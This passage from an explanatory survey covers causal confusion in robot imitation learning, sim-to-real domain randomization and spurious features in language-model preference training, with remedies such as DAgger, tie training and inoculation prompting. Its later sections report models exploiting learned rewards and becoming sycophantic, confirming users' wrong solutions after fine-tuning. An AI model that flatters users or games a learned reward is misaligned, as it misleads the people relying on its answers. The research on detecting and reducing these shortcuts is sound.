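But some sets of demonstrations contain no separating examples. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, imagine a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. Suppose the robot's action is a weighted sum of its inputs, and weights W reproduce every demonstration. If weights V give zero in every demonstration, then W + V fits equally well. When the cup is always 10 cm to the right of the bowl, "cup position minus bowl position minus 10 cm" is always zero, so adding any multiple of it to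 the robot's action doesn't change the fit. If the bowl is later moved, the quantity is no longer zero, and a robot that learned to use it reaches for the wrong place, however many demonstrations it had.

Dai and colleagues present this as a result of any correlation between inputs, but the algebra requires one input to be an exact linear function of the others. If the distance between cup and bowl varied even slightly, enough accurate demonstrations would identify W. The example is also closer to goal misgeneralization than the brake light is, because this robot may reach skilfully for a spot beside the bowl, whereas a car that never brakes simply drives badly.

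### Asking about the learner's own states

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, trains the agent in rounds. The agent first learns from ordinary demonstrations and then acts by itself. An expert then gives the right action for each state the agent reached, and the agent trains again on the old and new data together.

Spencer and colleagues describe how much this can reduce errors. Suppose a task lasts T steps and a cloned agent errs with probability ε at each step in states the expert visits. In the worst case, its first error takes it off the expert's path permanently. The first error can happen at any of the T steps and lead to up to T errors in total, so the expected number of errors can reach about T²ε. An agent that also errs with probability only ε in the states it reaches itself makes about Tε errors. For 100 steps and an error probability of 0.1%, that is up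 to 10 errors for cloning and 0.1 for DAgger.

DAgger also produces separating examples without anyone identifying the proxy. If the car brakes only when its brake light is on, and so fails to stop for a pedestrian, the expert labels each frame of the failure "brake" even though the light is off. A failed run might contain dozens of such frames, while an ordinary demonstration has one per stop. Like regret-based training for game-playing agents, DAgger collects data where the current agent does badly.

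The drawback is that the expert must remain available. De Haan and colleagues note that a human driver may be unable to enter the dangerous situations a half-trained car gets into. People also find it hard to give split-second commands to a machine that doesn't respond to them.

### Varying the starting state

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, ask less of the expert. They only require that designers can choose the state in which each demonstration starts, which is usually possible in a simulator or laboratory. Their method has four steps:

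1. Train a network to compress images into separate factors, as de Haan and colleagues did.
2. Record expert demonstrations from starting states drawn at random from the whole range of possibilities.
3. For each factor in the first image, check whether it depends statistically on any part of the starting state that also affects the expert's next few actions. If it doesn't, mark it as irrelevant.
4. Remove the irrelevant factors from the images and train by ordinary cloning.

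At the first moment, a randomly chosen pedestrian position has no connection with whether the brake light is on. Later on, the same past events have affected both, so almost everything correlates with everything else. The designers use the new data to identify the light as irrelevant and then remove it, so the data don't need to train the agent out of relying on it.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, the method never removes a factor the expert uses, though it may keep some that the expert ignores. They tested it on balancing a pole on a cart and on moving a two-jointed arm, with a coloured mark in each image that encoded the previous action. In both tasks, the agents did much better than ordinary clones. They nearly matched agents for which a person had covered the mark, though a gap remained in the arm task, probably because the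 network hadn't separated the factors perfectly. The method requires designers to measure the system's true starting state, but they don't need to know what the proxy is.

### Hiding the previous action

If designers already suspect that the previous action is the problem, they can change the learner and leave the demonstrations alone. Wen and colleagues split the agent's network into an encoder, which summarizes recent observations, and a decoder, which chooses an action from the summary. A third network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action from the summary, and the encoder trains to prevent this. In simplified form, the encoder and decoder minimize

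(error in predicting aₜ) − α · (adversary's error in predicting aₜ₋₁),

where aₜ is the expert's current action, aₜ₋₁ the previous one, and α the strength of the second term.

Consecutive actions are similar, so removing everything about the previous action would also remove much of what the agent needs to choose the next one. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the current action as an extra input. The adversary then already has the information that the two actions share, so the encoder removes only the remaining information about the previous action. The full method also penalizes the total amount of information in the summary.

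Their experiments compare this bias directly with new data from DAgger. Higher rewards are better:

| | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one observation | 275 | 363 | −38 | −79 |
| Cloning, two observations | 293 | 592 | 820 | −64 |
| Adversarial method | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 | −54 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 | −52 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 | −15 |
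| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 | −10 |

Without any new data, the adversarial method did about as well as DAgger with 100 expert queries, or better. With 1,000 queries, DAgger did better in all four tasks, and by a wide margin in two. In a harder humanoid task, both methods fell far short of the expert, even when DAgger had 500,000 queries.

Better behaviour again came with worse predictions. In Hopper, a version of the method without the penalty on total information earned more than twice the reward of ordinary cloning, but its prediction error on held-out demonstrations was about ten times as high. Wen and colleagues report that their method didn't yet improve results significantly when the observations were images.

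### Hiding objects and following the expert's gaze

In 2021, Park and colleagues introduced object-aware regularization (OREO), which doesn't require designers to know which object is misleading. A separate network assigns each part of an image one of a limited set of visual codes, which roughly correspond to objects. During training, OREO picks codes at random and hides every part of the image that has them, so the agent can't depend too heavily on any one object. But OREO hides relevant objects in the same way as misleading ones, and Pfrommer and colleagues point out that regularizing an agent to attend to several objects only weakens its reliance on the wrong one.

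*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) uses the expert's eye movements to tell the objects apart. An eye tracker records where the expert looks, and the researchers turn this into a map that is bright near recent and upcoming points of gaze. Training adds a penalty for differences between this map and the areas of the image that the network responds to most strongly. The agent doesn't need gaze data after training.

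They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and trained agents on the ordinary games and on versions that displayed the previous action. The table shows the average improvement over ordinary behavioral cloning on the same version.

| | Ordinary games | Previous action displayed |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Both | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Gaze helped most where there was a known distraction that people ignored, but it didn't eliminate the damage. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the previous action displayed still scored lower than ordinary cloning without that display. In DemonAttack, for example, displaying the action cut ordinary cloning's score from 734 to 263, and GABRIL raised it only to 437.

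Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem. Gaze shows which part of the image matters, but an agent may be able to infer its last action from the movement of the objects the expert was watching.

### Asking people to mark what matters

Dai and colleagues have the teacher identify the objects relevant to the task. The teacher sticks small markers on them, such as on the cup and the coffee machine, before a demonstration, and names relevant objects aloud while guiding the robot. Software blacks out everything else in the images. The robot learns to act from these images and to estimate the markers' positions. A second network then learns to extract the same features from complete images, so the robot can later work without markers or spoken instructions.

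CIVIL relies mainly on an inductive bias, but it can also diversify the training data, because the teacher can record "play data" that show the relevant objects in new arrangements without demonstrating any action. In one simulated task, the robot learned to pick up a red block from the left and right sides of a table. With 120 demonstrations, it also succeeded almost every time when the block was in the middle, while all the comparison methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Some of this advantage may have come from the play data, which ordinary behavior cloning didn't receive.

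A user study compared the methods more fairly by giving teachers equal time with each. Ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, and another five minutes to do so with markers and speech. They recorded an average of about 11 ordinary demonstrations and about 9 with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues then trained each method on seven minutes of this data. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests and ordinary cloning in about 40%. The study was small, with nine test arrangements and three training runs, and most participants had used robots before. Still, the time spent explaining seems to have helped more than two extra ordinary demonstrations.

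The teachers had to know what mattered for the task, but not what the robot might confuse it with. This is usually easier than naming the proxy, as the adversarial method requires.

### When copying is part of the exact solution

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found a form of causal confusion that more data of the same kind can't remove. They freeze a large pretrained robot model and add a small module that corrects its actions. When the robot is about to fail, an operator takes over. The module then trains on the difference between the operator's actions and those the base model would have taken.

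It seems natural to show the module the base model's action. Call this action b, the operator's action h and the module's correction Δ. The robot executes b + Δ, and the module's training target is h − b. Its error is therefore

Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h,

which is exactly the error of a policy that outputs b + Δ and tries to imitate the operator from scratch. Since the module knows b, it can simply subtract it. Every solution to the correction problem thus matches a solution to the imitation problem, whatever the training data.

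Suppose the operator would move the gripper 3 mm to the right. If the base model outputs 5 mm, the module learns to output a correction of −2 mm, and if the base model outputs 9 mm, a correction of −6 mm. The gripper moves 3 mm either way, so the base model contributes nothing. The module has to learn the operator's whole action from a handful of takeovers, in situations where a much larger model failed. The solution is to give the module only the size of the base model's step, not the action itself.

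The theorem is correct, but it doesn't imply that the robot will behave badly. With enough takeovers, a capable module would imitate the operator well and wouldn't need the base model. The equivalence also assumes that the module can be any function and that training minimizes only the error. Guo and colleagues' own training also penalizes large corrections, which favours smaller ones among solutions with equal error. Even when b is withheld, a large enough module could reconstruct much of it, because the base model computes b mostly from images and joint positions that the module also receives. Withholding b is thus best understood as an inductive bias that makes cancellation hard for a small module but doesn't rule it out.

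This bias had a large effect in a simulated test in which a robot placed a soft pad on a target:

| | Success rate | Overlap with target |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With module that doesn't receive b | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| With module that receives b | 40.0% | 50.9% |

The robot succeeded less often with the module that received b than with no module, and in many failures the gripper hovered over the target until time ran out. The correction did improve the overlap.

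New data also helped, because the takeovers came from the robot's own failures, as in DAgger. On a real connector-plugging task, two hours of takeovers raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% with the module. Retraining the whole base model on the same two hours with a version of DAgger raised it to only 20.0%. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, but the difference suggests that how a robot learns from separating examples can matter as much as having them.

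### Rewards learned from preferences

Robots can also learn a reward from people's preferences between recorded runs, much as the cheese-seeking mouse learned one from GPT-4's preferences. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that some learned rewards predicted held-out preferences almost perfectly but produced poor behaviour when agents trained on them, a failure similar to the one in cloning. Irrelevant features, mistakes in the stated preferences and missing information about the robot's state could all make the problem worse.

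A cloned agent drifts into unfamiliar states through its mistakes, whereas an agent trained on a learned reward has an incentive to seek them out if that reward is too high in situations the comparisons didn't cover. Tien and colleagues observed this pattern in agents that received high learned rewards but low true ones. Asking people to compare runs from the partly trained agent could supply the missing examples that separate the true causes of reward from features that only correlate with it, much as DAgger does for cloning.

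## Robots trained on randomized simulations and varied recordings

Collecting data on real robots is slow. RT-1, an early general-purpose robot model, learned from about 130,000 demonstrations that took 17 months to record on 13 robots (He and Xu, 2026, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*). Simulated experience is much faster to collect, but a simulator's images and physics never quite match reality. Domain randomization varies both so widely in training that the network may handle the real world as one more variation.

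*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces domain randomization to Jakobi, who in 1997 proposed completely randomizing every aspect of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomizing every aspect that does.

### Random textures

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each simulated image, they randomized:

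- the positions of the objects, and the number and shape of irrelevant ones ("distractors")
- the textures of the objects, table, floor, background and robot
- the camera's position, angle and field of view
- the number, position and type of lights, and the noise in the image

The textures were plain colours, gradients or checker patterns, and were not meant to look realistic. The target also had a random texture in every image, so the network could not use colour to find it and had to rely on shape and size.

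The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 webcam photographs of eight simple shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy with 10,000 training images fell considerably when they contained fewer than 1,000 different textures.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing how much to vary each property took a lot of trial and error. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this step at OpenAI. Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the cube, and a robot hand trained only in simulation had to carry them out. Their method, automatic domain randomization, works as follows:

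1. Start each property, such as friction or the size of the cube, at a single value measured or estimated from the real equipment.
2. Pick one property and set it to the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw all the others at random from their ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how well it does. After enough runs at that end of the range, take the average.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it back inward.

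Meanwhile, the policy trains in simulations whose parameters are drawn from the current ranges. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy ten times on the real hand. A full scramble took 43 successful steps, each a turn of one face or a flip of the whole cube.

| Randomization | Training | Average successful steps | Half scramble completed | Full scramble completed |
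|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 2 weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic | 2 weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic | Months, at larger scale | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |

Only the first two rows are an equal comparison, and neither policy made much progress. A simpler task, turning a block to a given orientation, provides better evidence for automatic widening. With equal training, the robot hand averaged 13.3 successes in a row with automatic ranges and 2.7 with ranges set manually.

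The policy seems to have used its memory to identify which simulation it was in. In simulated trials, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and flips became slower again after the researchers wiped its memory. Varied training can thus teach a policy to measure its surroundings rather than use one behaviour that works tolerably everywhere.

### Sim-to-real training in 2025 and 2026

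Randomization is still standard, but engineers now combine it with other methods. He and Xu describe two. One corrects the simulator, for example by replacing its model of the motors with a network trained on real measurements. The other trains the policy to infer the real physics from its recent experience, much as the cube-solving hand did. For some walking robots, randomizing the physics wasn't enough until researchers had improved the motor model. Simulation has also become much faster. By 2022, a four-legged robot could learn to walk on flat ground in under four minutes.

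For humanoid robots, *Imagine2Real* (2026) randomizes the simulator's physics, the robot's configuration, control noise, and the mass, friction and size of the objects the robot handles. Cloth and other soft materials remain difficult, and He and Xu conclude that more randomization does the least to close the gap between simulation and reality for these materials.

Researchers now also measure which kinds of variation matter. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used 100 simulated demonstrations per task regardless of what they randomized, then tested the model on a real two-armed robot. The table shows their results averaged over five tasks.

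| What varied in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distractors | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

The number of demonstrations was the same in every row, so the improvement came from variety alone. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation strengthens the link between what the robot sees and how it moves. If the table is always the same height, for example, a robot can learn to lower its gripper by a fixed distance without looking.

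This ranking doesn't apply everywhere. In *VLK* (2026), a simulated humanoid had to walk under altered lighting and camera conditions. It succeeded in 41% of trials when trained without visual randomization, 48% with only the camera randomized, 87% with only the lighting randomized and 90% with both.

A different training method helped Jin and colleagues' robot about as much as randomization did. In a separate experiment, a model that only imitated demonstrations from an unvaried simulator averaged 5.6% on the real robot. Adding reinforcement learning in the same simulator raised this to 33.4%, and adding randomization as well raised it to 42.8%. But reinforcement learning also supplies new data, because the robot practises in situations its own mistakes lead to.

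### What randomization costs

A policy trained for many conditions may do worse in any one of them. In Akkaya and colleagues' tests, a vision network trained without randomization misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation but by 129° in reality. With randomization, the error rose to 6.5° in simulation but fell to 7.8° in reality, which made the network usable on the real hand.

For movement, the equivalent drawback is excessive caution. A robot that can't tell whether the floor is slippery may walk slowly on carpet. Some methods are designed to increase this caution by training for the worst simulated conditions. He and Xu note that this helps when the real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

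Training also takes longer. In the block task, wider fixed ranges slowed learning from scratch, which is one reason to widen them gradually. The cube-solving hand trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

People still have to decide what varies. *Point Bridge* (2026) notes that setting effective ranges often requires careful tuning and substantial human effort. Language models have started to take over some of this work. He and Xu describe DrEureka, a system in which a language model chose the rewards and ranges and matched the results of human designers. Whether this extends to safety-critical choices is an open question.

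### Proxies that nobody varied

Randomizing a property breaks only the correlations that involve that property. When Tobin and colleagues left distractor objects out of training but kept the random textures, lights and cameras, the average error on real images with a single object rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, while the error on images with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. A network trained on one object at a time can succeed by finding whatever is on the table, and randomizing textures doesn't make that rule fail.

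Likewise, randomizing textures and friction in simulation could make the red-box robot better at reaching the north wall in real buildings, whether or not the box is there. Successful transfer from simulation is therefore no evidence that a robot learned the intended goal.

Automatic domain randomization has the same limit, because it widens only the ranges of properties that designers have listed. Even listing the box's position might not be enough. A robot that heads for the north wall would start to fail as the box moved away from that wall, and the algorithm would then narrow the range again, removing the examples that distinguish the box from the wall. The robot also trains on runs at the edge of the range, so it might learn to look for the box before the range narrows, but Akkaya and colleagues didn't test a case like this. The regret-based methods used in grid worlds instead concentrate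 training on levels where the agent does badly.

### More places or more demonstrations

Designers who record real demonstrations can choose where to record, though they can't randomize a scene at will. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) examined how much that choice matters for tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. People recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, and the researchers tested the resulting policies in rooms and with objects absent from the training data.

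The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − score = β · Nᵅ,

where N is the number of training environments, objects or pairs of the two, and β and α are fitted constants, with α negative. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With 32 pairs of environment and object, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. That was enough for success rates of 85% to 92.5% in new rooms with new objects, across four tasks.

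With 32 pairs, the mouse task reached a score of 0.93. According to the fitted curve, raising the score to 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many.

Variety alone also wasn't enough. In the pouring task, a policy with a vision network pretrained on other images scored 0.90, while one trained from scratch on the same demonstrations scored 0.03. Tobin and colleagues, however, found that pretraining made little difference once they had enough simulated images. Pretraining may matter most when designers can't freely generate data.

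### Fragmented datasets

The recommended strategy was to use one object per environment, which ties each object to a room. This is harmless when every recording shows the same task, because the room gives no information about which task to do, but it becomes a problem when different rooms come with different tasks.

Xing and colleagues found this problem in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. The collection combines many smaller datasets, each with little variety and hardly any visual overlap with the others. The researchers told three models trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of these datasets. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different dataset.

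Pooling can create such a correlation even if none exists within any single dataset. Suppose one laboratory films all its tasks from the left and another films different tasks from the right. In the pooled data, the viewpoint reveals which laboratory made a recording, and so narrows down the task. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, Xing and colleagues measure the strength of this link as

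4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset, measured as entropy in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the link has its maximum strength of 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the strength is one third.

This measure is relative, though. In both cases, the viewpoint still identifies the dataset with certainty, and no recording shows one laboratory's task from the other's viewpoint. Only overlap between the datasets can supply such separating examples.

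Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model. They trained it further on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints:

| Training data | Success after the swap |
|---|---|
| Two tasks, each with its own viewpoint | 20% |
| Plus generated images of each task from the other viewpoint | 55% |
| Plus a third task filmed from both viewpoints | 75% |

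Adding the third task worked best, even though the added data never showed either original task from the other viewpoint. The robot now had two possible tasks at each viewpoint, so it needed the instruction to choose between them. A rule such as "from the left, do the first task unless told to do the third" would still have fitted the data, so the model's inductive bias must have favoured following the instruction more generally.

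More variety can also make generalization worse. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoints, and success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

Reweighting existing data is another option. He and Xu describe ReMix, which uses distributionally robust optimization, the approach behind Group DRO, to set the weight of each part of Open X-Embodiment. It beat equal weighting by more than 40%.

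### Ignoring the instruction

A robot can ignore its instructions even when the viewpoint stays the same, if the scene alone is enough to identify the task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that several vision-language-action models still performed well on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, after the researchers removed the instructions. Given a different instruction in a familiar scene, the models tended to carry out the task they had practised there.

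*APT* (2026) shows why training does little to prevent this. Let v be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the action, and let H measure uncertainty. Then

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is how much the instruction helps predict the action once the scene is known. It can't exceed the right side, which is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. Suppose a kitchen scene comes with "pick up the cup" in 98% of recordings and "pick up the plate" in 2%. The right side is then about 0.14 bits, so the best policy that ignores instructions has an average training loss at most 0.14 bits higher than the best policy that reads them. If every scene had only one instruction, the difference would be zero.

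*APT* pretrains the part of the model that produces actions, because training it from random weights favours the simpler rule that uses vision alone. *LangForce* (2026) instead changes the training objective. It compares the model's predictions with and without the instruction and encourages actions that carry information about it. The method improved results on three simulated benchmarks and in two real pick-and-place settings.

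Other methods work after training, by comparing the model's actions with and without the instruction and exaggerating the difference. This could strengthen an opposite shortcut described in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement and the robot never locates the object. The paper's remedy is to amplify the effect the instruction has through the image and suppress its direct effect on the action.

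General-purpose models may depend less on familiar scenes. Guo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated tasks with altered camera positions and starting poses, which they chose because a specialized robot model did badly on them. GPT-6 Astra put a mug in a microwave in 94.8% of trials, and in 99.6% after the researchers added an operator's corrections to its prompt. But it sets target positions for the gripper only occasionally, so it can't yet make the continuous fine adjustments that some tasks require.

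## Language models fine-tuned on correlated data

Robots can learn to ignore their instructions when the scene alone predicts the right action. Language models take similar shortcuts when developers fine-tune them, or train them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, when people compare pairs of answers, the ones they prefer may also tend to be longer or more flattering. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the features that models exploit.

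### Learning from preferences

Developers of AI assistants commonly use one of two methods to train on such comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to score preferred answers above rejected ones, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, using a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline. The reward model and DPO both minimize the same kind of loss for each pair,

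−log(1 / (1 + e^−m)),

where m is the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer.

Moya and colleagues analysed this loss in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, which they presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In their theory, a model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. The margin m is β times the difference between the two scores, where a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original. For one intended feature and one spurious feature, and as long as the margins stay small, their equations reduce to

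weight on the spurious feature ∝ b − a·r/v.

Here a is the average amount by which the preferred answer exceeds the rejected one in the intended feature, and b is the same average for the spurious feature. The average product of the two differences is r, and the average square of the difference in the intended feature is v. The term a·r/v is the advantage in the spurious feature that we would expect from its correlation with the intended one.

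Suppose the intended feature is accuracy and the spurious one is length, and the two answers in each pair differ by +1 or −1 on each feature. The preferred answer is more accurate in 60% of pairs and longer in 58%, and the more accurate answer is the longer one in 75%. Then a = 0.2, b = 0.16, r = 0.5 and v = 1. With β = 2, accuracy gets a weight of 0.16 and length gets 0.08. The weight on length would be zero only if the preferred answer were longer in exactly 55% of pairs. Collecting more pairs from the same source makes the estimates of a, b, r and v more precise but doesn't change their true values, so it doesn't remove the weight on length.

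The theorem applies "generically", which excludes the important case where the probability that people choose one answer over another is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the intended features. In that case, DPO in this setting is a correctly specified logistic regression. With unlimited data and no penalty, it gives spurious features zero weight, however strongly they correlate with the intended ones. The model still relies on a spurious feature if that feature helps predict people's choices after accounting for the intended features. This could happen because people are biased towards long answers, or because the intended features are noisy measures of quality.

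Moya and colleagues' neural-network experiment had noise of this kind. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined people's preferences, and the intended and spurious features both depended on it. The noise scale was 1.0 for the intended features but only 0.15 for one shortcut feature. That shortcut predicted preferences well in training, so it is unsurprising that more data from the same source didn't help.

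### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. They pick one answer in each tie at random, label it as preferred, and leave the loss unchanged.

Random labels on ties still affect what the model learns, because the loss penalizes a confident wrong answer much more than it rewards a confident right one. Suppose the model favours the longer answer in a tie by a margin of 2. The loss is 0.13 if the random label agrees and 2.13 if it doesn't, for an average of 1.13. A model that is indifferent between the two answers has a loss of 0.69 either way. Training therefore pushes the margin on ties towards zero. The answers don't differ in the intended features, so the model can only reduce the margin by relying less on the spurious ones.

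Ties are separating examples, because the intended goal calls for indifference and the proxy calls for choosing the longer answer. They act like the penalty in ridge regression, but only on the features in which tied answers differ. If ties make up 25% of the training data in the example above, the same equations give these weights:

| Training data | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
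| No ties | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| 25% ties, with the usual difference in length | 0.172 | 0.055 |
| 25% ties, with 2.2 times the usual difference | 0.188 | 0.025 |

The weight on accuracy rises because length no longer partly substitutes for it. Ties with a large difference in length work better because they penalize any weight on length more.

Under an additional regularity condition, Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce reliance on spurious features in general. They also give a bound for a simple case in which the spurious features vary equally and independently. If a share t of the pairs are ties, the total spurious weight shrinks to at most

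(1 − t)λ / ((1 − t)λ + tσ²)

of its former size, where λ and σ² are the average squared differences in each spurious feature in ordinary pairs and in ties. For the last row of the table, this bound is 37.5%, and the weight on length actually falls to 31% of its former size.

### The network and the hotels

Neural networks don't cleanly separate intended features from spurious ones, so Moya and colleagues scrambled the features with a fixed random function before training their network on them. Making ties 25% of the training data raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% on test data with the spurious correlations reversed, without lowering accuracy on data like the training data. The benefit appeared only with larger training sets, because with few pairs most of the error came from having too little data.

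They also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose the better of two hotels from short descriptions. The better hotel depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven irrelevant details, such as the lobby's size and the building's age, correlated almost perfectly with quality in training. They used 5,000 ordinary pairs and added enough ties to make up 30% of the total. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the most impressive irrelevant details and the other had the least impressive. In "uninformative" ties, the irrelevant details still followed quality, so two hotels of similar quality had similar details.

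| Training data | Accuracy, correlations kept | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the ten-point difference between them in the last column must come from their content. But the reversed test may exaggerate the benefit, because a model that learned to *dislike* large lobbies would also do well on it. When the details carried no information about quality, informative ties improved accuracy by only 9 points, and uninformative ties improved it by almost as much.

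Even a small number of ties helped. In a separate experiment, accuracy with reversed correlations rose by 11 points when ties made up 10% of the data and by 22 points when they made up half.

### How far the results on ties extend

These tests are small and artificial. The language model has about a billion parameters, and the researchers controlled every correlation. The theorems assume a fixed set of features, small margins, and ties between answers with identical intended features. The last assumption seems the least restrictive, since the tied answers in the network and hotel experiments were only approximately equal in quality. In a linear model, ties still worked when the answers differed slightly in the intended features, as long as they differed much more in the spurious ones.

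Finding good ties in real data is harder. If designers know the spurious feature, they can take an answer and change only that feature. If they only suspect several, such as length and formatting, they can vary each one. Moya and colleagues also suggest combining answers to different prompts, which could vary many features that nobody has listed. With all three methods, ties work only against features that differ within the pairs.

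Someone also has to judge that the answers are equally good. In a discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter imagined a designer who can't observe true quality and can only assess it carefully but imperfectly. The reply conceded that ties can reduce reliance on what impresses a hasty judge, but can't make a model better than the careful assessment allows. If even careful judges fall for a persuasive error, they will call a wrong answer equal to a right one, and training on that tie will weaken the model's preference for the truth.

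### Choosing which ties to use

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already treats the two answers as equal. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore first train a model without ties, measure its margin on each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. Like regret-based training for game-playing agents, this concentrates training on cases the current model gets wrong.

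They also derive a more exact score that estimates how much each tie would reduce spurious reliance. In a linear model, its predictions differed from the measured effects by about 4%, and it correctly identified ties that would increase that reliance. But computing the score requires estimating how the whole model would respond to each tie. Ranking ties by margin performed about as well and only requires running the model on the answers.

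With 500 ties and the correlations reversed, the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were:

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Choosing safe answers, with emojis as the proxy | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. Selection doesn't require knowledge of the spurious feature, but the researchers used that knowledge to build the candidate ties. In the emoji task, for example, they made each tie by removing the emojis from a safe answer. Real collections of ties would contain mislabelled pairs, and selecting by margin might favour them, because a large margin could also mean that the model has correctly detected a difference in quality that the judges missed.

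### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Developers also fine-tune models on single example answers instead of pairs. If those answers show an unwanted behaviour, or fit a proxy as well as the intended goal, developers can write new answers or use inoculation prompting, which keeps the answers but adds an instruction to each training prompt. The instruction asks for the unwanted behaviour or describes the proxy, and developers remove it when they use the model.

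Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and all others 0, 1 or 2. They reversed the correlation in the test reviews. The inoculation prompts described the correlation, for instance by stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment.

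Without inoculation, training on these reviews greatly reduced accuracy on the test. The best inoculation prompt restored most of the lost accuracy, and even the worst of the six worked much better than ordinary training followed by a corrective instruction at test time. Prompts about the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, helped much less.

Every rating in the training data was correct, and no review contradicted the correlation between ambiance and a high rating. Inoculation therefore worked without examples that separated the two, relying instead on what the model had already learned. The model could already follow an instruction to rate some reviews higher, so fine-tuning put less pressure on it to learn that rule as a general habit.

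In the sycophancy experiment, which had the same structure, Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B Instruct on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user proposed a solution. The solution was always right, and the training answer always praised the user, agreed, and worked through the steps. Both "agree with the user" and "agree if the user is right" fit these data. After ordinary training, the model often confirmed wrong solutions. When the training prompts stated that the user's solution was correct, the model confirmed wrong solutions less often, both on these problems and on other tasks. Most of the prompts that had this effect also slightly reduced accuracy on the original problems.

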